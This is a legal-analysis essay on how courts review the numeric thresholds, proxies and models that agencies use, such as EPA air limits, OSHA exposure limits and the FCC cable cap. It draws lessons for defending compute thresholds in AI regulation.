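Hammond thinks the court's reasoning is badly wrong. She points out that courts have often accepted protective assumptions when data are missing, and that Congress seldom says what threshold agencies should use then. The judges were right that the Service had treated pessimistic assumptions as a legal requirement and had not defended them as a policy choice. But ignoring an effect that nobody can estimate is also a presumption, and it favors the fishery.

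The NRC won with a prediction about 250,000 years, while EPA lost in *International Harvester* over a prediction about cars due on sale within three years, so the amount of uncertainty does not explain who won. The agencies that won could say what would happen if a disputed assumption was wrong. The NRC had pessimistic figures elsewhere in its table to offset the zero, and EPA could show in *Huntsman* that a different parameter count led to the same model. In *International Harvester*, EPA did not indicate how far off its prediction might be. An agency that bases a threshold on a forecast should therefore recalculate the threshold under the assumptions its critics prefer and publish the results.

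Pessimistic assumptions are most likely to survive review where the statute calls for protection and scientists support them. The plurality in the benzene case said that an agency may use conservative assumptions, and so risk protecting people too much, if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports them. Elliott (2021) finds no sign that *Baltimore Gas* meant to replace that standard with a looser one. The Service ran into difficulty in the lobster case because it had to predict the likely outcome but deliberately predicted the worst case instead.

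### How closely should judges look?

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the judges of the D.C. Circuit disagreed about whether EPA could restrict lead in gasoline before science had confirmed that it caused harm. EPA had ordered refiners in 1973 to reduce the lead in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon by 1979. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. People also absorb lead from food, water and paint, and no study had isolated the harm done by car exhaust. The full court upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge Wright wrote that a danger is a risk of harm, so EPA did not have to prove actual harm first. He thought judges should study the evidence closely, but only to check that the agency's decision was rational. Under a precautionary statute, he would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect".

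Bazelon agreed with the result but thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to review mathematical and scientific evidence. He wanted courts to insist on procedures that would expose an agency's reasoning to scientists and the public. Leventhal replied that Congress had given judges the job of reviewing these decisions, so they had to learn enough science to do it. Judge Wilkey dissented because he found the case against lead in exhaust speculative. Later evidence supported EPA. Between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded gasoline fell, the average level of lead in Americans' blood dropped by more than a third.

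The Supreme Court rejected Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), an earlier round of the nuclear waste litigation. It held that courts generally may not require more procedure than the statutes do, but judges could still review the substance of agency decisions. In 1982 Bazelon struck down the NRC's zero-release assumption, while Wilkey dissented and accused him of posing as a "high public protector" against the nuclear age. In *Ethyl*, Bazelon had voted for the agency and Wilkey against it. Each had legal reasons for his votes, but a judge's opinion of the danger may also affect how much proof seems enough.

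Hammond thinks extreme deference is unjustified and prefers ordinary hard-look review. Many lawsuits that attack an agency's science are really objections to its policy. A court can avoid taking sides by asking why the agency trusted one study more than another. She adds that judges who write clear opinions explain technical decisions to Congress and the public, who will never read the record. She also cites Fisher, Pascual and Wagner (2015), who studied decades of litigation over air-quality standards. They concluded that judges at their best make agencies more rigorous by requiring them to state their own criteria, which courts can then use in later cases.

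She says most courts that cite *Baltimore Gas* still examine the evidence, as Garcia did in *Huntsman*. If so, the phrase does little harm, but in a 2023 exception she cites, a federal district court in Washington gave the Army Corps of Engineers "extreme deference" on its choice of models without showing how the Corps had answered EPA's criticisms of them.

The best reply to Hammond is that close review lets judges' own views influence the outcome more. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, studied appeals court votes on decisions by EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were considerably more likely to find conservative decisions arbitrary than liberal ones, and judges appointed by Republicans showed the opposite pattern. The rat experiment in *Gulf South* also shows that a careful judge can misjudge statistics.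 Hammond's version of hard-look review limits both problems because judges check the agency's answers instead of producing their own. It cannot remove them, because judges still have to decide whether an answer is adequate.

Deference to science also gives agencies a reason to exaggerate how much of a decision is scientific. In *The Science Charade*, Wagner (1995) argued that agencies setting standards for toxic substances present policy choices as scientific conclusions, partly to protect themselves in court. Some questions sound scientific, but no feasible experiment can answer them. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who called such questions "trans-science", calculated that detecting the genetic effect of a very small dose of radiation would take about eight billion mice. An agency that sets a limit at such a dose has to make an assumption about its effect. If the agency calls that assumption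 a scientific finding, the public cannot see that officials decided how much risk to accept. Wagner's simplest remedy is for agencies to state what the science shows, how certain it is, and which parts of the decision are policy choices.

Candor about policy choices has worked where the statute left room for policy. The Supreme Court upheld the NRC's zero while calling it a policy judgment, and the D.C. Circuit did much the same with EPA's ozone limit of 0.075 ppm. OSHA openly relied on a policy about carcinogens in the benzene case, and the Fisheries Service openly favored whales, but both lost because their statutes, as the courts read them, did not allow those policies. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program warns that *Loper Bright* and *Seven County* together have strengthened the incentive to describe every conclusion as technical. But disguising a policy choice as science is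 risky if the agency's own scientists disagree, because their memos will usually be in the record.

Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, go furthest in the agencies' favor. They accept that an agency must have reasons for what it does, but they argue that under deep uncertainty those reasons may not settle every choice. Suppose an agency has good grounds to set a limit, the evidence supports anything from 10 to 20, and nobody can assign probabilities to the values in that range. The agency then has a reason to choose some number but no reason to prefer 14 to 15. Further research may cost more than it is worth, and leaving the danger unregulated is also a choice. Gersen and Vermeule consider picking 14 rational, even though it is arbitrary in the ordinary sense. By the same logic, an agency might reasonably plan for either the worst case or the average one, and a court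 should not insist on either.

The argument is right about the last step, and the line-drawing principle already excuses agencies from showing that 14 is better than 15. It is less convincing about how often agencies reach that point. A court that accepted every claim of deep uncertainty would let agencies get around *State Farm* and reward them for not gathering evidence. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, could have measured the air in a random sample of homes. An official with a free choice between 10 and 20 may also pick the figure that spares a favored company, whereas a coin toss treats every company alike. The agency should at least have to show how it found the limits of the range and why it could not narrow them.

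Gersen and Vermeule also argue that courts already behave much as they recommend. By their count, agencies won roughly nine in ten of the arbitrariness challenges the Supreme Court decided over about three decades. But the Court picks its cases, and agencies do less well in the courts of appeals, where judges in Miles and Sunstein's study voted for them about two-thirds of the time. Agencies also win most NEPA cases, according to surveys Columbia Law School cites. Ruple and Race (2020) found that only about one in 450 NEPA decisions led to a lawsuit between 2001 and 2013. None of these counts separates disputed predictions from other issues. They also leave out rules that agencies weakened or dropped because they expected to lose.

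## Defending a proxy and the test that measures it

An agency can have good reasons for the number it chose and still lose in court because the number is based on a poor proxy, or because the proxy can't be measured reliably. Someone challenging a threshold of 10^26 operations could argue that computing power is a poor guide to danger, or that two competent engineers would get different totals for the same model. The agency has to answer these arguments separately, because showing that a quantity is a good proxy doesn't show that it can be measured reliably, or vice versa.

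### A gas model for a solid

In 1990 Congress listed 189 hazardous air pollutants and let factories put off a stricter set of rules for six years if they cut their total emissions of those pollutants by 90 percent. A factory could cut one pollutant by less if it cut another by more. But if the smaller cut was in a "high risk" pollutant, one that might endanger public health even in small quantities, extra cuts in listed pollutants that weren't high risk counted for only a tenth of their amount. EPA had to decide which pollutants were high risk.

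EPA did not study how each chemical spreads. It modeled one imaginary gas, which a factory released at 20°C from a single ten-meter stack, at ten tons a year. The model predicted a concentration nearby of 5.02 micrograms per cubic meter of air, and EPA used that figure for every pollutant. It then looked up the highest concentration that a person could breathe for 70 years without harm. A pollutant was high-risk if the predicted concentration was at least ten times the safe one. For MDI, an ingredient of polyurethane foam, the safe concentration was 0.05 micrograms:

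5.02 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 100

But MDI is a solid at 20°C, hardly evaporates, and usually spreads as fine particles. EPA replied that factories probably emitted it at higher temperatures, so it would behave like a gas, but the record showed that MDI is still solid at 37°C. In the D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), Judge Ginsburg found no rational relationship between "the model and the molecule" and struck down the designation.

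Ginsburg wrote that a model is useful because it simplifies, and that an agency does not have to justify it again for every chemical. EPA won one of the arguments about how well its model fit MDI. The manufacturers said that MDI leaks from many points in a factory instead of rising from a stack, and EPA admitted that its model exaggerated the effect of leaks. But the manufacturers had not shown that MDI was unusual in this respect, so EPA could keep the simplification.

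EPA weakened its defense by applying its proxy rigidly. It had first planned a "reality check", under which a pollutant could be classed as high-risk only if at least one factory reported emitting more than ten tons a year. It dropped the check because small factories did not report. The manufacturers had data showing that no factory emitted that much MDI, but EPA dismissed the data as irrelevant. Ginsburg wrote that the more inflexibly an agency applies a model, the more closely a court will examine the agency's response to specific evidence that the model fits poorly. An agency can therefore make a crude proxy easier to defend by letting a company show that the proxy does not fit.

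EPA had also never checked which kind of harm each figure in its database was meant to prevent. It had said it was concerned with serious effects such as cancer, reproductive harm and death, but the safe concentration for MDI came from a study in which rats developed nasal lesions that may have been reversible.

The D.C. Circuit (2000) later held, over one dissent, that EPA could use its toxicity test for some wastes but not for waste from old gasworks. The test imitated conditions in a municipal landfill, and EPA lacked evidence that gasworks waste ended up in one. A court can therefore uphold a proxy in general but reject it for one group of companies.

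### Coarse particles

In the decision that briefly revived the nondelegation doctrine, the D.C. Circuit (1999) also struck down EPA's limits on coarse particles. These are between 2.5 and 10 micrometers across and come mainly from crushing and grinding. EPA had concluded that they harm health independently of fine particles, for which it was setting a new limit. But to regulate the coarse ones it kept an old measure, PM10, which counts every particle under 10 micrometers. The annual PM10 limit was 50 micrograms per cubic meter, so the amount of coarse dust that a region could have depended on its fine particles:

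With 15 micrograms of fine particles: 50 − 15 = 35 micrograms of coarse particles

With 5 micrograms of fine particles: 50 − 5 = 45 micrograms of coarse particles

EPA argued that the health studies had used PM10 and that the two limits would work together. The judges found that neither point explained why a region with less fine dust should be allowed more coarse dust. EPA also cited its existing national network of PM10 monitors. The judges refused to consider this because the Clean Air Act requires EPA to base these standards on health alone.

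In its next review EPA proposed to measure coarse particles directly, but after public comments it went back to PM10, this time with a scientific reason. City air contains more fine particles, so a PM10 limit allows less coarse dust in cities, where the evidence of harm from coarse dust is strongest. Fine particles also carry contaminants that stick to coarse ones and make them more dangerous. A single limit on coarse particles would have been too strict in the countryside and too loose in cities, and EPA did not know enough to set separate limits. The D.C. Circuit upheld the use of PM10 in *American Farm Bureau* (2009), the same decision that sent back the annual limit on fine particles.

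The 2009 judges treated the earlier ruling as a complaint about EPA's explanation. That was generous, since the court had said in 1999 that the separate limit on fine particles itself made PM10 arbitrary. Still, EPA had answered the objection by showing that the variation had a purpose. It offered no calculation showing that the reduction in coarse dust matched the extra danger, and the court did not ask for one.

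An agency may use a rough measure that is easy to administer if the agency shows a rational relationship between the measure and its target. Ease of administration can help justify the choice only if the statute lets the agency consider it. A legislature could settle that question in an AI statute by instructing the agency to prefer a quantity that developers can calculate before training.

*Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* (McGarity and Wagner, 2003) reviews 30 years of lawsuits over EPA's models and reaches a similar conclusion. Judges know that models simplify, and they don't expect perfect data, but they do expect an explanation. The article advises agencies not to use a model that doesn't fit what they are modeling, and adds that measurements usually beat a model's prediction. EPA made losing more likely when it refused to look at the actual emissions of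 MDI.

### 428 limits in one rule

After losing the benzene case, OSHA lost again when it tried to regulate faster. Since its creation it had issued only 24 health standards for particular substances, and it calculated that reviewing the rest one by one would take decades. In 1989 it issued a single rule with limits for 428 substances. It drew on the recommendations of an organization of industrial hygienists, and about 90 percent of its final limits were identical to the organization's.

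Industry groups thought many of the limits were too strict, while the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, thought they were too weak. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, struck down the whole rule in *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992). Judge Fay accepted that OSHA could regulate many substances at once and rely on outside experts, but held that the agency had to support each limit with separate evidence.

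OSHA estimated that its exposure limits would together prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year, but for most substances it gave no estimate of the risk. Its limit for bismuth telluride apparently rested on one study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times that concentration. It cited no study at all for vegetable oil mist. OSHA said that it had applied safety factors, which set a limit below the level that the evidence supports, but it did not explain how it chose the factor for each substance. Its limit for vinyl bromide was too lenient, because by OSHA's own estimate 40 in every 1,000 exposed workers would still die under it.

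OSHA's cost estimates had the same weakness. To decide whether dry cleaners could afford the new limit on perchloroethylene, a solvent they use, OSHA compared their costs with the revenue of all personal services, including funeral homes, beauty shops and photography studios. The industry said the true burden was more than ten times OSHA's estimate.

The decision was harsh. Fay conceded that OSHA might have had no other practical way to update its limits, but told it to ask Congress for a new law. Congress did not pass one, and most of OSHA's limits still date from 1971. The judges applied the substantial-evidence test in OSHA's statute, which they considered stricter than ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review, so an AI agency under the APA would have somewhat more leeway. But if it set one compute threshold for general models and another for biological ones, as Executive Order 14110 did,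 it should expect to justify both.

### Water fleas, minnows and false positives

Permits under the Clean Water Act limit the amounts of particular pollutants in wastewater. A mixture can be harmful even when each pollutant in it is within its limit, so states also forbid "toxic pollutants in toxic amounts". To test for toxicity, laboratories put living organisms into the wastewater at several dilutions and compare them with organisms in clean water. EPA approved the methods in 1995, revised them after settling a lawsuit, and reissued them in 2002. Power companies, cities and other dischargers then challenged four of the methods, which used fathead minnows, water fleas and green algae. The D.C. Circuit upheld all four in *Edison Electric Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), in an opinion by Judge Randolph.

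The dischargers first objected that EPA had not proved the tests accurate. A laboratory can check a test for mercury by adding a known amount of mercury to pure water. It cannot do this for toxicity, which is defined here by the test itself, so there is no independent value to check the result against. Randolph accepted that EPA could not check for a consistent error in one direction, but the agency could still show that repeated tests of the same sample gave similar results.

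The two sides disagreed about how similar the results were. Both used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by their average. EPA got about 0.43 and the dischargers got 1.47 from essentially the same data. EPA used the original results, which record the percentage of wastewater in the mixture at which harm stops. The dischargers first converted these into toxicity units by dividing 100 by the percentage, so that 25 percent became 4 units. The conversion changes the answer. Suppose three tests of one sample give 10, 50 and 90 percent, which are 10, 2 and 1.1 units:

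In percentages: 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80

In toxicity units: 4.90 ÷ 4.37 = 1.12

Randolph called the dischargers' method a mistake. EPA's figure was within the range of 0.03 to 0.64 for chemical tests the agency had already approved. But a plant cannot tell from either figure how often it would break its permit, because a result above 4 units is the same as one below 25 percent.

The dispute over false positives was also about how to define the term. EPA counted a false positive when a test found toxicity in a clean sample, which happened in 1.3 percent of cases overall and in no more than 5 percent for any one method. The dischargers claimed rates from 12.5 to 56 percent, but they counted every result above the median for its sample as a false positive. By that definition, even a very precise test could produce false positives about half the time.

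The challengers had reason to worry that a plant with a limit of 3 units might usually score 2 but occasionally score 4, which would count as a violation. Randolph replied that the same variation would let some plants pass that should fail, and that every water test has this problem. EPA had also designed its methods to favor the plants, allowing up to 20 percent false negatives but at most 5 percent false positives.

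Even a low error rate adds up. If a plant with perfectly clean water took a test every month, and each test had an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, its chance of at least one in a year would be:

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46 percent

EPA had itself warned regulators not to seek a civil penalty based on a single test. Randolph stressed that he was upholding the method and not any particular result, which a plant could still dispute in an enforcement case. The plant could not dispute the method there, because the Clean Water Act required any challenge to the method to be brought when EPA issued the rule.

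EPA also had evidence on the remaining objections. More than 90 percent of the laboratories in its study completed the approved tests correctly, and EPA withdrew some other methods because it could not find enough laboratories to try them. The dischargers doubted that the tests predicted harm in western streams, whose chemistry differs from that of eastern ones. EPA had studies of several western waters, and Randolph thought it unrealistic to demand a study of every stream in the country.

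Finally, the dischargers argued that because regulators would use the results as evidence, the methods had to satisfy *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which requires trial judges to keep out unreliable expert evidence. Randolph rejected this in a footnote because evidence rules govern what a court may hear at trial, not how an agency establishes a test. But where EPA's own scientific criteria resembled *Daubert*'s, the agency had to explain any departure from them.

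### Forty decibels or twenty

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was less careful about how signal strength is measured. In 2004 it made rules for companies that deliver broadband over power lines. The lines leak radio signals that can interfere with amateur radio. Engineers may measure the signal near a line and calculate its strength farther away. The FCC assumed that below 30 megahertz the signal drops by 40 decibels each time the distance grows tenfold. Amateur radio operators submitted three British studies suggesting a drop of only 20 decibels.

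In field strength, 40 decibels is a factor of 100 and 20 decibels is a factor of 10. If an engineer measures a signal at 3 meters, the estimate at 30 meters is one-tenth as strong under the FCC's assumption as under the amateurs' figure. A power line that exceeds the limit under the amateurs' figure could therefore meet it under the FCC's.

The FCC dismissed the British studies in one sentence, saying it had received no new information with a convincing argument for change. In the D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), Judge Rogers sent the figure back for a proper explanation. Judge Kavanaugh dissented on this point because he thought an agency facing conflicting evidence could keep its existing figure until it had better data. Keeping an existing figure is often reasonable, but the FCC had designed this one for other devices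 and never explained why it suited power lines.

### Showing the data

The amateurs also won because the FCC had withheld part of its evidence. The duty to disclose goes back to the D.C. Circuit's *Portland Cement Association v. William D. Ruckelshaus* (1973), which concerned EPA's emission limits for new cement plants. The court held that an agency may not base a rule on data that, "[to a] critical degree, is known only to the agency". The agency must disclose the technical studies it relies on early enough for people to comment on them.

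The FCC had relied on five field studies by its own engineers, which it released only after issuing the rule and with passages blacked out. One blacked-out page still showed its heading, "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL" (broadband over power lines at the frequencies amateur radio operators use). The judges read the full pages privately and found test summaries, recommendations and comments on method. Rogers held that an agency may trust only part of a study, but may not conceal the rest if it relies on that study.

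The duty covers studies that the agency relies on, not every internal memo, and the challenger must also show that it would have had something useful to say. In the MDI case, the court held that EPA did not have to take comments on its whole database of safe concentrations, because people could object whenever EPA used a figure from it in a rule. The FCC had not claimed that the blacked-out passages contained trade secrets or other confidential material, so Rogers did not decide how the duty applies to such material. An agency that based a binding rule on a classified benchmark would need an exemption from the usual procedure.

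Kavanaugh agreed that precedent required disclosure but thought the precedent wrong. Section 553 of the APA requires an agency to publish either the substance of its proposal or "a description of the subjects and issues involved", but does not mention data. In *Vermont Yankee*, decided after *Portland Cement*, the Supreme Court had told judges not to add procedures to those in the statute. Rogers answered that the court was adding nothing, because people cannot comment meaningfully on evidence they have not seen.

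Kavanaugh has the stronger argument on the text, and he has since joined the Supreme Court. But Judge Tatel offered another basis for disclosure. Section 706 requires courts to review "the whole record", and a study that an agency relied on is part of the record, including the passages that weaken the agency's case. Tatel's argument would hold even if the Supreme Court overruled *Portland Cement*. It would be less useful to a challenger, who might see the study only after suing, too late to submit a rival analysis during the comment period.

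### Questions for whoever defends the proxy

Before issuing a rule that depends on a proxy, an agency should be able to answer these questions:

1. What harm does the statute aim to prevent, and what evidence connects it to the quantity being measured?
2. Why not measure the harm directly? If the answer is convenience, does the statute allow that reason?
3. Which companies does the proxy fit badly, and how can they prove it?
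4. If one method produced several thresholds, what evidence supports each of them?
5. How much do results differ when competent people measure the same thing, and how often would that put a company on the wrong side of the threshold?
6. Could a critic repeat the calculation using only what the agency published before comments closed?

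## Changing a number, or keeping it, as the facts change

A threshold that was reasonable when an agency set it can be out of date a few years later. Companies may object to a change because they relied on the old figure, but if the agency keeps that figure, someone may sue because the evidence has changed.

### Changing course

Some federal appeals courts used to review an agency's reversal of policy more strictly than its first decision on a subject. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). FCC staff had not treated a single passing swear word on television as indecent. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe awards, the FCC announced that one word could be enough. It then applied the new policy to remarks by Cher and Nicole Richie on Fox, though it did not fine the network. A lower court found the change arbitrary, partly because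 the FCC had not shown why its old reasons no longer held.

Justice Scalia, writing for a majority of five, disagreed. An agency that changes its policy has to show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy, but it does not have to prove that those reasons are better than the old ones. It owes a fuller explanation when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier findings, or when people have serious reliance interests in the old policy. Scalia added that a court may fault an agency for not collecting data it could easily get, but may not insist on "obtaining the unobtainable", such as a controlled study that exposes children to swearing for several years.

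If an agency raised a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations because the paperwork cost more than it had expected, an ordinary explanation would be enough. If the agency had earlier found that models above 10^26 could help someone build a weapon, and now said that only models above 10^27 could, it would have to explain what was wrong with the earlier finding. If it instead lowered the threshold to 10^25, a developer might be halfway through a training run planned around the old figure. The agency could still make the cut, but it would have to consider that developer's reliance on the old threshold and perhaps allow a transition period.

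In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Department of Labor lost because it had ignored car dealers' reliance on its earlier policy. Since 1978 it had treated service advisers at dealerships as exempt from overtime pay, and dealers had built their pay plans on that exemption. The department reversed itself in 2011 with almost no explanation.

The Supreme Court turned these principles into a two-part test in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). A court asks whether the agency changed its policy and, if so, whether it acknowledged the change, gave good reasons and considered serious reliance on the old policy. Two makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids said that the FDA had told them no particular kind of study was necessary, then rejected their applications for lacking long-term or randomized trials. The justices unanimously found no change on this point. The FDA had never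 promised in its guidance to accept weaker evidence, and had warned that it considered literature reviews "a less robust form of support". One company had submitted a survey in which 83 percent of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them quit smoking, but the FDA found that the survey was not tied closely enough to the company's own flavored products.

Vague guidance therefore makes it hard to show that an agency changed its position, which helps the agency but leaves companies unsure what to do. The Court also left open whether the test covers nonbinding guidance, because neither side had disputed it. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) notes that, according to Justice Alito, a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. A developer that ignored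 a threshold because officials seemed unlikely to enforce it would thus have a weak reliance claim.

### The 30 percent cable cap

In 1992 most American homes that wanted pay television could buy it from only one company. Congress worried that a very large cable company could kill a new channel by refusing to carry it, so it told the FCC to set "reasonable limits" on the number of subscribers one company could reach. The FCC chose 30 percent in 1993. By 1999 it was measuring the cap against all pay-television subscribers, including those with satellite dishes, and it justified the figure in three steps:

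A new channel needs 15 million of about 80 million subscribers: 15 ÷ 80 ≈ 19 percent, rounded up to 20

It will reach only about half of the subscribers open to it: 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 percent

The two largest companies may both refuse it: (100 − 40) ÷ 2 = 30 percent each

The D.C. Circuit struck down the cap in *Time Warner Entertainment v. FCC* (2001) because the FCC had divided by two. The statute let the FCC guard against one very large company or against several acting jointly. But the FCC had no real evidence that cable companies would collude, and two companies that separately decide a channel isn't worth carrying have done nothing unfair. The FCC's own arithmetic supported a cap of 60 percent without that division. The First Amendment also counted against the agency, since the cap limited how many people a cable company could speak to. The judges told the FCC to consider satellite television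 when it reconsidered the cap, because a viewer whose cable company refuses a channel may be able to switch to satellite.

The FCC took more than six years, and in December 2007 it adopted 30 percent again. This time it assumed that only the largest company would refuse the channel. It estimated that a channel needed about 19 million subscribers to have a good chance of surviving, and that it would reach only about 27 percent of the subscribers of the companies that carried it:

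19 million ÷ 0.27 ≈ 70 million subscribers who must be open to the channel

70 million out of nearly 100 million ≈ 70 percent

100 − 70 = 30 percent for the largest company

The FCC estimated in 1999 that a channel needed access to 40 percent of the market, and in 2007 that it needed 70 percent. It had replaced nearly every part of the calculation but got the same final answer, which would make a judge suspicious even if it was a coincidence.

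The D.C. Circuit struck down the cap a second time in *Comcast v. FCC* (2009). By then, satellite companies had roughly a third of the market, phone companies were selling television over fiber, and there were several times as many channels as in 1992. The FCC's model still assumed that a channel refused by the largest cable company could reach none of that company's subscribers. The agency replied that people are reluctant to switch providers, but its own record indicated that about half of satellite customers used to have cable. It also said the effect of satellite competition was hard to measure. Judge Ginsburg answered that a hard problem may justify simplifying assumptions but not leaving out a variable that obviously matters. He was particularly annoyed because the court had told the agency in 2001 to consider satellite competition.

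The omission could have moved the number a good deal. Suppose that a quarter of the largest company's subscribers would switch to get a channel it refused. Only three-quarters of them would then be lost to the channel, and the cap could rise:

30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 percent

The real figure may have been much smaller than a quarter, since few people change providers for a channel they have never seen. The FCC might have won if it had estimated the figure, even crudely, and shown how the cap depended on it.

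An agency regulating a fast-changing market should therefore expect its inputs to become outdated while it is writing the rule, and certainly while defending the rule in court. It can publish the formula along with the number, identify the inputs likely to change, and commit to recalculating when they do. A compute threshold based on the amount of training needed to reach a dangerous capability has the same weakness as the cable cap, because training methods keep improving.

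### Supercomputers and desktop computers

Hardware repeatedly overtook an earlier US computing threshold. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers, which can help design nuclear weapons, and measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The threshold for a supercomputer was 195 MTOPS in 1991, and the government raised it to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 it set different levels for different groups of countries. In the group that included China, Russia and India, civilian buyers needed a license above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers above 2,000.

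Congress then slowed the updates. After an American company's computers were found at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, a 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to that group of countries. The President could raise the level, but had to report to Congress and wait 180 days. Ordinary computers soon reached that level. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as so powerful that the government classed it as a supercomputer. President Clinton announced a higher notification level that July, which took effect in January 2000. Within weeks he had to announce another increase. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in 2000, and by early 2002 the licensing threshold for those countries was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian level of 1996.

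Computer makers won most of these increases by lobbying rather than suing. But the increases could not fix a problem with the measure itself. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded in 2000 that the controls were ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many cheap machines below the threshold to match the performance of one above it. An agency that keeps raising a threshold should periodically check whether it is still measuring the right thing.

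### When the agency will not update

Under section 553(e) of the APA, anyone may petition a federal agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. If the agency refuses, the petitioner can usually ask a court to review the refusal. In 1999 a group of private organizations petitioned EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused in 2003. It said it lacked the authority. It also said that regulating would be unwise even if it had the authority, because the science was uncertain and the President preferred voluntary programs and negotiations with other countries.

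In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new motor vehicles. Justice Stevens said that courts review such refusals very deferentially, since an agency has to choose where to spend its limited time and money. But EPA had to base its reasons on the question in the statute, whether the gases endangered public health or welfare, rather than on its preference for other policies. Scientific uncertainty could justify a refusal only if it was so profound that EPA could not make a reasoned judgment about the danger, and then EPA had to say so. The Court did not order EPA to regulate the gases.

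The D.C. Circuit had applied a similar approach to a numeric limit in *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987). Some trainers made show horses step higher by hurting their front legs, a practice Congress had tried to stop. The Department of Agriculture allowed chains of up to 10 ounces around the leg. A study the department had commissioned then found that 10-ounce chains could injure horses. The department kept the limit and gave the court only a couple of conclusory sentences to explain why. The court sent the matter back to the department, and was more willing to intervene because the study had undermined a fact the original limit depended on.

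A petition to the agency is probably the best route for someone who thinks an AI threshold is obsolete. The petition should identify the factual assumption behind the threshold and attach evidence that the assumption is now false. The agency can more easily refuse a general complaint that technology has advanced.

An agency may also fail to answer a petition. Section 706(1) of the APA lets a court compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) the Supreme Court limited this power to specific actions that the law requires. So a statute saying that an agency "may" update a threshold would not be enough. In 2009 several groups petitioned EPA to lower its 2001 standard for lead dust on floors, which was 40 micrograms per square foot. EPA agreed to act but had not proposed a rule eight years later. In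 *In re A Community Voice* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that EPA had a duty to act and ordered it to propose a rule within 90 days. EPA lowered the standard to 10 micrograms per square foot in 2019.

Such lawsuits take a long time to arrive and to finish. According to Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules*, the D.C. Circuit is considering two environmental groups' claim that EPA has refused for 25 years to set standards for every type of incinerator.

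A fixed review cycle makes delay easier to prove. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its air-quality standards every five years. EPA missed the deadline for particles and issued its 1997 standards after a court ordered it to finish the review. A judge enforcing such a deadline can tell the agency when to decide but not what number to choose. California's yearly review of its AI definition produces only a recommendation, while the European Commission must itself keep the AI Act's 10^25 figure current.

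### Fine particles, from 12 to 9

EPA's latest change to its annual limit on fine particles led to *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on June 26, 2026. In December 2020, under the first Trump administration, EPA had kept the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. In March 2024, under President Biden, it cut the limit to 9.

The two decisions differed partly because of new studies and partly because the two Administrators read the studies differently. In 2020 the Administrator stressed the uncertainties. He took the mean of the average particle concentrations in the main American studies and got 13.5, which was above the existing limit of 12. His successor looked at the lowest of the averages, which by then was 9.3, and set the limit just below it. EPA's scientific advisers disagreed in 2020 about whether 12 was low enough, but in the later review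 they unanimously agreed it was not. Most of the panel had changed by then, though one of the two members who served both times had supported 12 in 2020 and changed his or her mind.

The judges upheld the cut. The new Administrator had acknowledged that his analysis differed from his predecessor's and explained that the difference came from the new evidence, the advice and his reweighing of the older studies. That is roughly what *Fox* requires, although the court relied mainly on its own air-quality cases. The challengers also argued that people had relied on the five-year cycle and that a change after four years was unfair. The court briefly rejected this argument because Congress had expressly allowed earlier revisions.

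Industry groups had a better argument about why EPA had not chosen 10. EPA itself had said that a limit 15 to 18 percent above a study's average would generally keep people's exposure below the levels for which it had the strongest evidence of harm:

9.3 × 1.15 ≈ 10.7

9.3 × 1.18 ≈ 11.0

On that reasoning, a limit of 10 would have been safe enough. The Administrator answered that he wanted to protect people who live where concentrations are highest, and that a limit below 9.3 would do so. The court accepted this judgment as permissible but said the record allowed others, so a limit of 10 would probably have survived too.

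Unusually, EPA changed sides during the case. It defended the new limit at oral argument in December 2024. After the change of administration, it asked the court several times to pause the case, saying it planned to replace the rule. In November 2025 it instead asked the judges to vacate the rule and called any future rulemaking "irrelevant". It now agreed with industry that the agency could revise the limit early only after the "thorough review" that the Clean Air Act requires every five years, and that the agency should have considered cost.

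The court rejected both arguments. Congress used the word "thorough" in the sentence about five-year reviews and left it out of the next sentence, which allows earlier reviews. If EPA had to examine every relevant study before each early revision, it could not respond promptly to important new evidence. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when setting these standards, and the court saw no difference between setting a standard and deciding whether to revise it.

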